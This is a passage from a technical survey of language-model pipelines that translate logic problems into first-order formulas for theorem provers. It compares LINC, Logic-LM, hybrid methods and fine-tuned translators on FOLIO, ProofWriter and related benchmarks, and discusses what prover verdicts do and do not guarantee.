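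If the premises contain the contradictory formulas Cat(tom) and ¬Cat(tom), resolution combines them into the empty clause in one step, without using the negated conclusion. The same proof therefore works for every conclusion and its negation.

Sometimes the error is in the original text rather than the translation. Kim and colleagues found two contradictory stories in FOLIO, with seven conclusions between them. In one, James works in the lab, but a later premise states that he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job. The contradiction in the other is less obvious. People who work in student jobs need to earn money, and Hannah works in student jobs, but the last premise states that if she needs to earn money, then she does not need to earn money. A faithful translation of either story must also be contradictory. The guarantee still holds, but it is worthless because the premises can't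 all be true in any situation.

LINC's two calls to the prover can reveal a contradiction among the premises, but some search strategies would miss it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one, called set of support, that can stop a prover from combining two premises, because premises are usually consistent. Every step must then involve the negated conclusion or something derived from it. If the conclusion were that James is tall, and no premise mentioned height, a prover restricted in this way could make no inferences in either call. LINC would then return Uncertain even if the premises contradicted each other.

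### Correct verdicts from wrong formulas

The guarantee leads from correct formulas to a correct verdict. The reverse inference fails. Suppose a model translates "All cats are animals" as

∀x (Cat(x) ∧ Animal(x))

which means that everything is a cat and an animal. The prover can still prove that Tom the cat is an animal, and the label True is correct. It can also prove that the Eiffel Tower is a cat, but nobody will notice unless a conclusion happens to ask about something of that sort.

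The label Uncertain is even easier to get right by accident. It was the correct label for 69 of the 203 conclusions in the version of FOLIO's validation set that Kim and colleagues used. A translator that left out every premise but translated the conclusions correctly would get all 69 right, because a prover can neither prove nor refute those conclusions without premises.

A wrong verdict is also hard to interpret. Brunello and colleagues note that the mistake could be in one or more of the formulas. It could also be in none of them, if the correct label relies on background knowledge missing from the text. They suggest testing the same premises with several conclusions, each of which depends on a different subset of them. For the cat example, adding the conclusion "The Eiffel Tower is a cat" would be enough. Such tests make mistakes less likely to go unnoticed, but no finite number of them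 can show that the formulas are right.

### What Uncertain can mean

To justify the label Uncertain, a pipeline has to establish that no proof exists, which is harder than finding one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) explains why. In 1930 Kurt Gödel proved that a first-order formula is valid, meaning true in every structure, exactly when it has a proof from a certain set of axioms. A program can check whether a string of characters is a proof, so by checking all strings in order of length it will eventually reach any proof that exists. To test whether P₁, …, Pₙ entail C, the program searches in this way for a proof of (P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ) → C, and the search never ends if there is none.

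If C doesn't follow, this program runs forever. A few years after Gödel's proof, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no program can list all the formulas that are *not* valid. If one could, someone could run both programs and wait for the formula to appear on one of the lists. Because no such program exists, entailment in first-order logic is only semi-decidable.

Olausson and colleagues write that the prover may take a long time because the general problem is "NP-hard". This is true but understates the difficulty. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Given enough time, exhaustive search can solve many NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. But no algorithm can decide every case of first-order entailment, however long it runs.

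Three premises are enough to cause this problem. Suppose that every number is smaller than some number, that no number is smaller than itself, and that if x is smaller than y and y is smaller than z, then x is smaller than z. The conclusion to test is that seven is lucky. The premises don't settle this, but resolution can go on forever deriving that there is a number larger than x, one larger than that, and so on. A model builder that tries ever larger finite structures won't help, because these premises are true only in infinite ones.

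Many simple problems, including those about moths and about Mia, use only predicates with one argument, and a program can always find the answer to such problems. Things that satisfy exactly the same predicates are interchangeable, so with k predicates a structure never needs more than 2ᵏ things. Mia's problem has three predicates, so checking all structures with up to eight things would settle it.

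Only one of the codes that Prover9 can return when it finds no proof supports the label Uncertain. According to the Prover9 Manual's *Running Prover9* (2009), this code means that the prover "ran out of things to do". That shows no proof exists if the search strategy is complete, but some strategies give up completeness for speed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If the prover stops because it reached a limit, a proof may or may not exist.

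A pipeline can mistake a prover's timeout for a finding that no proof exists. Garrette and Klein's interface raises an exception when the prover reaches a limit, but a comment in the same code says the prover "will return false" if it runs out of time. A developer who handled the exception by returning false would make this mistake at every timeout.

The most direct evidence for Uncertain is a pair of structures like the two for the moth problem. A reader can check such structures by hand if they are small. Prover9 has a companion model builder, Mace4, which can also help people debug their formulas, according to the Prover9 Manual's *Mace4 (Models And CounterExamples)* (2009). In the failed sample of Mia's problem, for instance, a structure in which Took(Mia, Logic) is true and TookLogic(Mia) is false would show the mismatch.

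Even then, the result is about the formulas. Uncertain is correct for the text only if the premise formulas have lost nothing that bears on the conclusion, and True and False require that the premise formulas have added nothing. The background theory also matters for Uncertain, because a structure in which A is both a cube and a tetrahedron matches no real situation, so it is no evidence that the text leaves a question open.

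### The arithmetic of voting

Longer problems give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model translates each sentence correctly with probability 0.98, and its errors are independent, it gets all six formulas of a typical FOLIO problem right with probability 0.98⁶, or about 0.89. For the twenty or so formulas of a ProofWriter problem, the probability is about 0.67. Some errors don't affect the result, since a proof may not need the mistranslated premise, but a syntax error in any formula makes the whole sample unusable.

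Voting is meant to compensate for such errors. Suppose that each of three samples gives the right label with probability 0.7, that they are independent, and that all wrong samples give the same wrong label. The majority is right if all three samples are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

With ten samples and ties broken at random, the probability rises to about 0.90. But if the samples are all right or all wrong together, it stays at 0.7 however many there are.

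The higher figure may not apply to LINC, because its ten samples are independent only for a given problem, and 0.7 may be an average over very different problems. If every sample is right on 70% of problems and wrong on the rest, voting changes nothing. Voting can also lower accuracy. Suppose samples are always right on half the problems and right with probability 0.4 on the other half, so the average is again 0.7. On the harder half, a majority of three is right with probability only 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352, so overall accuracy falls to 0.676. With ten samples it falls to about 0.63.

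Whether voting helps therefore depends on the kind of error. Kim and colleagues had models translate the same problems several times, and the translation of "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" used "there is" in one run and "for all" in another. If most samples get the quantifier right, voting will outweigh the wrong ones. Voting is much less likely to supply Person(Harry), because the text never states it, so every literal translation will leave it out.

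Counting labels also gives a proof and the lack of one equal weight. Suppose nine samples come out Uncertain and one comes out True. If the only errors are omissions, the True must be correct, because losing information can't create a proof. The majority vote would still reject it. Accepting any proof from any sample would fix this, but then one fabricated axiom in one sample could decide the answer. Which rule is better depends on how often models add information compared with how often they lose it, and those rates can't be derived by logic.

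A proof certifies the prover's verdict for the given formulas, but it does not cover anything that happens afterward, including how a model reports that verdict.

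## Accuracy experiments: a prover against the model's own reasoning

To study how often models lose or add information when they translate, most researchers have used an indirect measure, the number of correct labels. They test a model twice on the same problems. In one test the model only translates and a prover does the deduction, and in the other the model does the deduction itself.

In 2023, using a prover raised accuracy in nearly every condition, sometimes by a very large amount. Strong reasoning models now do about as well without one on the standard problems, but provers can still help when proofs are long or finding the answer takes a lot of searching.

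### LINC's results with 2023 models

Olausson and colleagues started from the 204 problems in FOLIO's validation portion and dropped 22. Four had expert formulas with unbalanced brackets, ten had a different number of formulas than premises, and in eight the expert formulas led Prover9 to a different label than the dataset gives. Of the remaining 182 problems, 65 have the label Uncertain, so a program that always answered Uncertain would score 36%. On the 360 ProofWriter problems, guessing gets a third right. There are 60 of these at each proof depth. (The paper prints 50, but 20 problems for each of three labels make 60.)

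The smallest of the three models, StarCoder+, has 15.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Olausson and colleagues used a search tool from the model's developers to confirm that neither dataset was in its training data.

| Model | FOLIO: LINC | FOLIO: best baseline | ProofWriter: LINC | ProofWriter: chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder+ | 56.0% | 41.8% | about 82% | close to 33% |
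| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 54.9% | 96.4% | about 44% |
| GPT-4 | 72.5% | 75.3% | 98.3% | about 72% |

(Olausson and colleagues give some of the ProofWriter results only as differences, so the approximate figures come from subtraction.)

On ProofWriter, StarCoder+ with the prover was more accurate than GPT-4 with chain of thought. On FOLIO, the prover helped less as the models got better, and with GPT-4, LINC scored slightly lower than chain of thought. That difference could easily be due to chance. Olausson and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the problems where exactly one of the two methods is right. Of the 53 such problems, chain of thought got 29 right and LINC got 24. A fair coin tossed 53 times would give a split at least that uneven 58% of the time (p = 0.58).

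The results by proof depth suggest why the prover helped so much on ProofWriter. With chain of thought, GPT-3.5 did better than chance when the conclusion was already among the premises, and somewhat better than chance when the proof took one step. From two steps on, its accuracy was at chance. GPT-4 stayed above chance at every depth, but its accuracy fell as the proofs got longer. With LINC, both models scored close to 100% at all depths. A model that only translates has the same task however many steps the proof takes. StarCoder+ lost some accuracy on deeper problems even with LINC, and Olausson and colleagues think this was because it struggled to translate the larger problems.

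Scratchpad, in which the model writes the formulas and then chooses the label itself, was no better on ProofWriter than asking for the label directly. On FOLIO, StarCoder+ did no better with either method than it would have by always answering Uncertain. So writing formulas was of little use to the models by itself, and LINC's gains came from the prover. It is unclear from the accuracy figures whether the models were unable to reason with their formulas or ignored them and answered from the English.

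On FOLIO, voting improved LINC's accuracy but not chain of thought's. The gain was largest for the weaker models, which often wrote formulas that Prover9 rejected.

### How LINC and chain of thought fail

With GPT-4 the two methods were about equally accurate on FOLIO, but they failed in different ways. Olausson and colleagues describe three main types of failure for LINC:

- The formulas leave out something the text takes for granted, such as that Harry, who read *Walden*, is a person.
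- The formulas leave out something the text states, because of how the model chose its predicates. NaziGermanPolitician(HeinrichSchmidt) is an example.
- Prover9 rejects the formulas. This happened with 38% of StarCoder+'s outputs, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 13% of GPT-4's.

Formulas that plainly mean something else than the sentence were rare with GPT-4.

Chain of thought also failed in three ways. Sometimes the answer didn't match the reasoning. Asked whether platypuses are reptiles, GPT-4 wrote that nothing in the premises suggested they were, and then answered False instead of Uncertain. It also made invalid deductions, as when it reversed the rule about Mike's visa. And it missed proofs that were hard to find. One problem has premises to this effect:

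- Nothing that can transport multiple passengers is empty.
- Every airline can transport multiple passengers.
- Every plane is empty.
- Every Boeing 707 is a plane.
- There are no Greyhound planes unless Greyhound is an airline.

The conclusion, "A Greyhound is a Boeing 707", is False because assuming it leads to a contradiction. If a Greyhound is a Boeing 707, then it is a plane, so it is empty, so it can't transport multiple passengers, so it is not an airline. But then there are no Greyhound planes, which contradicts the assumption. GPT-4 wrote ten chains for this problem, and none of them started by assuming the conclusion. Prover9 starts with that assumption because it always works by contradiction.

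LINC answered Uncertain for 57% of the problems, compared with 41% for chain of thought. When LINC answered True or False, it was right 93% of the time, a higher precision than chain of thought's 81%. But its recall was lower, because it found only 60% of the conclusions that were True or False, while chain of thought found 75%. One would expect high precision and low recall if the formulas mostly lose information.

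At least one method was wrong on 74 problems, but both were wrong on only 21. Sixteen of those 21 problems were ambiguous or faulty. One "premise," for example, reads in full "Either Zaha Hadid's design style or Kelly Wearstler's design style." In one of the other five, LINC used both the predicate NotLiveAtHome and the negation of LiveAtHome, which Prover9 could not connect.

Olausson and colleagues also measured how similar the methods' mistakes were. For each pair of methods, they divided the number of problems where both gave the same wrong label by the number where at least one was wrong. The three methods without a prover scored between 0.52 and 0.56 with each other, but between 0.14 and 0.22 with LINC. If GPT-4 could use the right answer whenever either LINC or chain of thought found it, it would get 161 of the 182 problems right, or 88%. Nobody had a way to always choose correctly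 between the two in 2023, but the figure suggested that combining them could be worthwhile.

### Logic-LM, SatLM and problems that need search

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models …*, list similar gains for other systems of the time. With GPT-4, Logic-LM beat chain of thought by 11.6 percentage points on ProofWriter and by 12.4 on LogicalDeduction, a set of puzzles about the order of objects. CLOVER, a later system that translates sentences piece by piece and checks the results, gained 18.7 and 5.3 points on the same datasets with GPT-4o. Wang et al. also credit SatLM with reducing the planning and calculation mistakes typical of chains of thought.

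How much a solver helps depends on the kind of problem. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) tested GPT-4o, which does not write a long reasoning trace before it answers, on several kinds of problem, including zebra puzzles. In these puzzles, clues determine who lives in which house, with which pet and so on. Solving one usually means trying a value and backtracking when it leads to a conflict. With chain of thought, GPT-4o solved 28% of the puzzles and 9% of the hard ones. When it saw one example and wrote the clues as constraints for a Python solver, it solved 72%, and 62% of the hard ones. Even CodeLlama-13B, a much weaker model, solved 35% this way.

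The result was the opposite on EntailmentBank, where a conclusion follows from several facts in ordinary English and the steps depend on what the words mean. GPT-4o reached 82% with chain of thought and 27% when it wrote a program in the logic language Prolog. The comparison is a bit unfair to Prolog, because its prompt contained no example for this dataset, and examples helped a lot with the zebra puzzles. But the main difficulty, as with Harry in LINC, is that the text omits a rule every reader knows, so the program lacks it too. He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a problem leaves little unstated but requires a lot of search.

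### Reasoning models of 2025

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four strong 2025 models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. They removed extras that earlier systems had used, such as voting and repair. Each model wrote one formalization, and a solver ran it once. If the formalization didn't run, the system guessed at random. In the other condition, the model reasoned step by step and answered.

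On ProofWriter problems of depth 5, the models scored between 96.4% and 98.6% with chain of thought and about 98.7% with a solver. On PrOntoQA, a dataset of short deductions about invented creatures, all of them scored 100% with both methods. On LogicalDeduction, every model scored higher without the solver, by one point at most. Given worked examples before its chain of thought, GPT-5 reached 99.6% on ProofWriter, higher than its score with the solver.

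With GPT-4 in 2023, by contrast, LINC was ahead by about 26 points on ProofWriter. Wang and colleagues point out that the examples, repair loops and votes of earlier systems may have enlarged such gaps. This can't explain LINC's result, because Olausson and colleagues gave the baselines the same number of examples and votes. Most of the change probably comes from the extensive training in step-by-step reasoning that companies have since given their models. Some of it may come from models having seen the two datasets, which have been public for years. A model that remembers a label can repeat it when answering directly, but in a solver pipeline it would have to write formulas that lead to that label.

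A difference reappeared on longer problems. Wang and colleagues adapted the method behind ProverQA, a dataset in which a program builds a proof and a language model turns it into a story. They generated problems with up to 17 steps:

| Steps in the proof | Chain of thought | One formalization and a solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
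| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

Four other language models classified 169 of the mistakes GPT-5 made when using chain of thought. About three quarters were faulty reasoning, such as an invalid step or a misread premise, and 18% involved an invented fact. On the longest problems, one in eight mistakes was an empty or broken output.

The solver version lost accuracy too, even though a solver can handle long proofs. The translation is probably the reason, since longer problems give a model more chances to use predicates inconsistently. The results for each label fit this explanation. In the longest problems, the solver version was right on 98% of the Uncertain conclusions but only 58% of the True ones and 56% of the False ones. If many formalizations had failed to run, random guessing would have lowered accuracy on the Uncertain conclusions as well. So most of the formulas ran, but some lacked a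 link that the proof needed.

It isn't clear how far the solver's advantage extends to ordinary text. The problems started out as formulas, which probably makes them easier to turn back into formulas, and Wang and colleagues treat the advantage as an upper bound. But they also threw out every problem where a language model's answer disagreed with the solver's label. This must have removed some problems that models find hard, which would make the measured advantage smaller.

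Smaller models produced more erratic results. With a solver, Qwen3-32B improved from 90% to 95% on ProofWriter, but GPT-5-nano fell from 99% to 45%, so close to chance that most of its formalizations probably didn't run. The smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1 produced almost no usable formulas because they kept trying to solve the problems in ordinary language despite the instructions.

### LINC's own code with newer models

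The most direct update of LINC's experiment comes from Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*. They ran LINC's published code, with its original prompts, on the same 182 FOLIO problems. The five models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash, most of which are their makers' smaller and cheaper ones. They also used 225 problems from ProofWriter and 210 from the hard part of ProverQA, where proofs take six to nine steps. These are the average accuracies over the five models:

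| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 80.0% | 83.2% | 65.4% |
| Chain of thought | 80.9% | 87.0% | 65.0% |
| LINC | 78.0% | 96.4% | 64.8% |
| One formalization with a shared vocabulary, and Prover9 | 77.5% | 97.2% | 71.5% |
| Logic-LM | 83.1% | 81.6% | 73.9% |
| Hybrid Reasoning | 88.4% | 96.8% | 78.8% |

On FOLIO, LINC is 2.9 points behind chain of thought, compared with 2.8 points with GPT-4 in 2023. Both methods have gained between five and six points since then, so better models have improved the translation about as much as the deduction. The newer comparison somewhat favors LINC, which takes ten samples per problem while chain of thought takes one.

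On ProofWriter, LINC's lead is 24 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only about one for GPT-5 Nano, which Canoğlu and Qara ran at high reasoning effort. GPT-5 Nano scored 97% with LINC, although it did very badly when Wang and colleagues gave it a solver. The prompt, the notation and the number of attempts evidently affect accuracy a great deal, so we can infer little about provers in general from one pipeline's low score.

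ProverQA supports the same point. Its proofs are long enough that a prover should help, yet LINC did no better than chain of thought. The method in the fourth row, which first writes a vocabulary for all the formulas to share, scored more than six points higher than both. LINC may have done worse than this method because each problem has about 18 premises and LINC has no list of predicates to keep their translations consistent.

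Logic-LM's scores are hard to interpret. Canoğlu and Qara switched off its repair loop but let it fall back on chain of thought when its formulas didn't run. On FOLIO and ProofWriter, its formulas failed to run more often than LINC's. Its 83.1% on FOLIO therefore combines the solver's answers with answers from chain of thought.

The pipeline in the fourth row is still cautious, as LINC was in 2023. On FOLIO, about 91% of its True answers and 99% of its False answers were correct, but it found only 71% of the True conclusions and 62% of the False ones. The models' own reasoning has also become more cautious. Canoğlu and Qara also had the models write out a proof step by step in a fixed format and then give a verdict. On the three datasets with an Uncertain label, the models called 27% of the True conclusions and 31% of the False ones Uncertain, and hardly ever confused True with False. They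 now tend to stop before finishing the proof, whereas chain of thought in 2023 typically erred by claiming too much.

*QMFOL* (2026) presents generated problems in monadic first-order logic, where every predicate takes one argument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 80% of them right at high reasoning effort. It called 30% of the False conclusions Uncertain and labeled a quarter of the Uncertain ones True or False. GPT-5.4 scored 60% with reasoning switched off.

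### Using a prover only when the model is unsure

Hybrid Reasoning, in the last row of the table, is Canoğlu and Qara's own method. It starts from the step-by-step proofs just described, in which each step cites the premises or earlier steps it relies on. The program translates each step separately and uses Prover9 to check whether it follows from the premises or steps it cites. The program keeps the model's verdict if it is True or False. If the verdict is Uncertain, Prover9 tries to prove the conclusion, and then its negation, from the premises together with the steps that passed the check.

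Averaged over the models, this method was more accurate on FOLIO and ProverQA than every other method in the table, and the differences were statistically significant. A score of 88% on FOLIO may be near the maximum, since Olausson and colleagues found that at least 16 of the 182 problems were ambiguous or faulty. Most of the improvement came from giving Prover9 a second try at problems where the model had given up. Adding the checked steps helped further on FOLIO and ProverQA. Also letting the prover overrule the model's True and False verdicts lowered accuracy slightly.

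Across all datasets, the prover changed 378 Uncertain verdicts, and 326 of the new labels were correct. Of the 52 wrong labels, 41 came from contradictory formulas, which can result from misreading an "either … or". The program tries to prove the conclusion first, so contradictory premises produce the answer True. The share of False conclusions labeled True rose from 2.7% to 6.0%.

The individual checks are useful even when they don't change the answer. On FOLIO, the model's own verdict was right 87% of the time when every step of its proof passed, and 79% when only some did. But most of Hybrid Reasoning's True and False verdicts are the model's own, without a complete proof from the premises to the conclusion. The method is more accurate than LINC because it accepts these verdicts, which means giving up part of LINC's guarantee.

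### Two reasons for using a prover

People have used provers with language models partly because the models were bad at deduction. This was a strong reason in 2023, when GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing on proofs of two or more steps, but it is weaker now. Strong models solve nearly all the standard short problems without help. The failures on longer problems come from 2025 models or small, cheap 2026 models, and the strongest current models would probably do better.

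Some evidence still supports the old argument. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, tested questions that require combining several legal rules or mathematical facts, including legal cases missing one link in the middle of the chain. Letting a program do the deduction raised accuracy by up to 35 points. They report that chain of thought stayed well behind and that extra reasoning effort brought diminishing returns.

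The other reason to use a prover is to get a check that doesn't depend on the model. Even if a model's chains of thought are right 99% of the time, they come from the system whose answer is in question, so a reader who wants to be sure has to go through every step. A program can check a formal proof, whichever model wrote the formulas. This argument doesn't get weaker as models improve. Canoğlu and Qara similarly recommend their hybrid to people who mainly want accuracy, and full translation of the problem to people who need a certificate.

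However, the certificate covers only the deduction, so how much independence a prover provides depends on the formulas. Li and colleagues point out that a valid derivation from a premise that misrepresents the source is just as convincing as a made-up chain of thought. They partly address this by restricting which predicates the model may use in the facts it supplies. For example, the model can't state that a contract is void if a rule is supposed to establish that, but it can still get the permitted facts wrong. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) likewise describes the quality of the formalization as the bottleneck in many current pipelines.

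### What accuracy cannot show about the formulas

Wrong formulas can produce correct verdicts, most easily when the label is Uncertain, which requires no proof. In Canoğlu and Qara's FOLIO experiment, the five models together produced about 705 correct answers with one formalization and Prover9. The recall figures imply that about 313 of these (44%) were Uncertain.

When the answer is True or False, Prover9 has found a proof, but the proof may use a premise that isn't in the text. Wang and colleagues warn that accuracy, even when measured only on formulas that run, doesn't guarantee that the formulas mean the same as the text.

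Better models have also made accuracy harder to interpret. StarCoder+ did little better than guessing on ProofWriter without LINC, but got about 82% right with it. It can't have worked out most of the answers by itself, so its formulas must have contained the information that Prover9 needed. The newer models get 80% of the FOLIO problems right when they only have to give a label. LINC's prompt shows them the conclusion along with the premises, so they could work out the answer first and then write formulas that produce it, and their accuracy would look the same as if they had translated faithfully.

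## Experiments on writing, repairing and checking the formulas

When a pipeline like LINC gives a wrong answer, either the formulas didn't run or they ran but meant something different from the text. Two figures help separate these failures. The execution rate is the share of formalizations that the prover or solver accepts, and the accuracy among formalizations that run is the share of accepted formalizations that lead to the right label. If the pipeline gives no answer when its formulas don't run, its overall accuracy is the product of the two. For example, an execution rate of 80% and an accuracy of 90% among formalizations that run give 72% overall.

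The second figure can be misleading. A method whose formulas run only on easy problems will look accurate because the hard problems are excluded. Wrong formulas that happen to give the right label also count as successes.

### The formal language and the prover

Many formal languages can express the same problem, and developers have rarely explained their choice. Beiser and Penz (2025), in *Making LLMs Reason?*, argue that developers should choose the formal language that models write best, since a program can usually convert one format into another without changing the solution. They also recommend names that help the model, such as those in Rains → WetStreet instead of p1 → p2.

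The experiments compared Pyke's rule language with Answer Set Programming, in which a solver looks for sets of facts that fit the given rules. They also varied how much extra information the prompt contained. The largest differences were 53 percentage points in overall accuracy and 49 points in accuracy among programs that ran.

A larger comparison by Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, added first-order logic in two notations, the usual symbols and the plain-text notation that LINC uses. Prover9 did the deduction for both. These are the average overall accuracies on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, for seven models and eight styles of prompt:

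| Language | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pyke | 45.8% |
| Answer Set Programming | 53.9% |
| First-order logic, LINC's notation | 60.4% |
| First-order logic, usual symbols | 65.3% |

The standard errors are between 2.5 and 3 points, so first-order logic is clearly ahead of Pyke, but the difference between the two notations could be due to chance. If that difference is real, it is mostly because formulas in the usual symbols ran more often, since the two notations were about equally accurate when their formulas ran.

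The best language also depends on the model. Llama-8B, a small open model, averaged 55% with LINC's notation and 7% with Answer Set Programming, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did best with Answer Set Programming, at 89%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also depended heavily on its output limit. With LINC's notation, it averaged 21% with a limit of 2,048 tokens and 80% with a limit ten times as high, presumably because its reasoning trace used up the lower limit.

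Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared three provers and solvers. Their prompts contained one worked example, and they allowed no repairs or guesses. The table shows GPT-4o's results, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Dataset | Prover or solver | Execution rate | Overall accuracy | Accuracy among those that run |
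|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Prover9 | 84% | 66.5% | 79% |
| FOLIO | Z3 | 40% | 36% | 90% |
| ProofWriter (open-world) | Prover9 | 97.3% | 95.7% | 98% |
| ProofWriter (open-world) | Z3 | 75% | 74.2% | 99% |
| ProofWriter (open-world) | Pyke | 99.8% | 79.2% | 79% |

Pyke accepted nearly everything GPT-4o wrote for ProofWriter, but a fifth of the answers were wrong. Pyke's language is too limited for the FOLIO problems, so it isn't in the FOLIO table.

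On FOLIO, Z3 accepted fewer than half as many formalizations as Prover9, but a larger share of its answers were correct. One reason may be that Z3 requires a program to declare every predicate before using it. If a model declares TookLogic and then writes Took, Z3 reports an error, so the user knows something went wrong, whereas Prover9 answers Uncertain. The formalizations that Z3 accepted may also have come from easier problems. Prover9 still gave more correct answers in total.

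Lam and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between execution rate and overall accuracy for Prover9, and conclude that a model that can write Prover9's language usually gets the content right too. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because they count every formalization that doesn't run as a wrong answer, so each failure to run lowers both figures. Gemini 1.0 Pro is a counterexample, since 87% of its Prover9 formalizations on ProofWriter ran but only 62.5% of its answers were right.

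Execution rates can also change when a company updates its model. Lam and colleagues reran SatLM's ProofWriter experiment with GPT-3.5, and the execution rate fell from 99% to 20% because the model kept leaving out a bracket after "ForAll".

### Building the formula from a syntax tree

*NL2Logic* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026) has the model identify one piece of logical structure at a time, while an ordinary program writes the formula, including its brackets. The model first classifies a sentence as a single statement or as one whose outermost element is a quantifier or a connective such as "and". In "All people who regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine", the outermost element is "for all". The model records it, rewrites the rest with x as the subject, and treats the result as a new sentence. This continues until only single statements such as Drink(x) and Dependent(x) are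 left.

The result is a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the formula are nested. The program goes through the tree twice, first to declare every name and predicate, then to write the formula in the solver's language.

Putra and colleagues compared this with grammar-constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the rules of the formal language. That method can't ensure, for instance, that a predicate has the same number of arguments in every formula. They tested 13 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. These are the FOLIO results for Google's Gemma 2 models:

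| Model | Correct syntax: constrained decoding | Correct syntax: NL2Logic | Right labels: constrained decoding | Right labels: NL2Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 56% | 92% | 27% | 35% |
| 9 billion | 77% | 98% | 53% | 38% |
| 27 billion | 81% | 99% | 61% | 40% |

NL2Logic nearly eliminated syntax errors, but the two larger models got far fewer labels right with it. Putra and colleagues suggest that breaking up a sentence too much can hurt when the sentence doesn't divide neatly from the outside in.

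In another experiment, NL2Logic replaced Logic-LM's usual translation step. The execution rate rose to 99% for every model on both FOLIO and ProofWriter, compared with 1% to 94% with Logic-LM's own prompts. Accuracy on FOLIO was between 26% and 41%, while always answering Uncertain would give about a third. A model with one billion parameters reached 38%, three points below the largest model, which suggests that the method itself limits the score.

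This is probably because NL2Logic translates each sentence separately. It is designed to use the basic form of each word to keep predicates consistent, but it has no way to connect a premise about a father to a conclusion about a parent. ProofWriter's templates repeat the same words, so this problem matters less there, and the best model reached 91%.

Some errors remain within single sentences. Words with a hidden negation, such as "unable", can send the method into a loop, in which it rewrites "John is unable to walk" as the negation of "John is not unable to walk", and so on. The paper's own worked example seems to contain a related mistake. The sentence is that Rina is either a student who is unaware that caffeine is a drug, or not a student and aware of it. The printed formula is

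(Student(Rina) ∧ Aware(Rina)) ∨ (¬Student(Rina) ∧ ¬Aware(Rina))

which makes her aware if she is a student and unaware if she isn't. The syntax is perfect, so a solver would accept it.

### Fine-tuned translators

Another option is to train a model specifically for translation. An early example is LogicLLaMA, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on MALLS, a collection of 34,000 pairs of sentences and formulas they had generated with GPT-4, and reported that it performed about as well as GPT-4 at a much lower cost.

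Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025), in *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, combined MALLS with a second collection, Willow, to get almost 50,000 pairs. They trained six models on most of them and tested on 9,990. They counted a translation as correct if Z3 could prove it equivalent to the formula in the dataset. Z3 cannot prove equivalence when the predicate names differ, so they also scored the translations after matching predicates with similar spellings.

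| Model | Equivalent | Equivalent after matching names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples in the prompt | 18.2% | 29.1% |
| LogicLLaMA, with examples | 18.7% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with examples | 18.1% | 30.5% |
| Flan-T5-XXL, fine-tuned | 38.8% | 54.8% |
| Flan-T5-XXL, fine-tuned and given a list of predicates | 69.1% | 69.2% |

Flan-T5-XXL has 11 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1. Its lead is partly due to training on the dataset's naming conventions, which the general models had little chance to learn. In this test, a correct formula counts as wrong if its predicates differ from the dataset's.

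In the last row, the list contained the predicates of the correct formula mixed with irrelevant ones. With only the correct predicates, the score was 70.3%, so the irrelevant predicates did little harm. Such a list shows the model how to spell the predicates and how finely to divide the sentence, for example whether to use PassedSomeExam or separate predicates for exams and passing them.

Someone formalizing a new text doesn't have this list of predicates. Vossel and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the predicates first and then write the formula with them. This lowered the score to 28.3%, well below direct translation, because mistakes in the predicted list carried over into the formula. The dataset has nearly 63,000 distinct predicates, more than one for every sentence, so most appeared too rarely for the model to learn when to use them.

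A shared vocabulary did help Canoğlu and Qara on ProverQA, perhaps because it only had to make the formulas consistent with each other, not with a formula someone else had written.

Training on separate sentences doesn't teach a model to keep its predicates consistent across a whole problem. On FOLIO's arguments, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 39.7%, and an older Llama model that other researchers had trained on FOLIO scored 37.4%. If these scores count all three labels, they are again close to the score from always answering Uncertain.

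### Repairing formulas that don't run

Logic-LM's repair loop only revises formulas that the solver rejects. *Logic-LM* reports that with GPT-4 on FOLIO, 79.9% of formalizations ran before any repair, and 80.4% of those gave the right label. Repair could therefore help directly with only the remaining fifth of the problems.

Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, measured the effect of successive repairs on AR-LSAT, a set of 230 logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. GPT-4o wrote one Z3 program for each puzzle:

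| Repairs allowed | Execution rate | Accuracy among those that run | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 41.1% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 46.9% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 37.3% | 36.5% |

Two repairs were enough to make almost every program run, but more than half of the programs still gave wrong answers.

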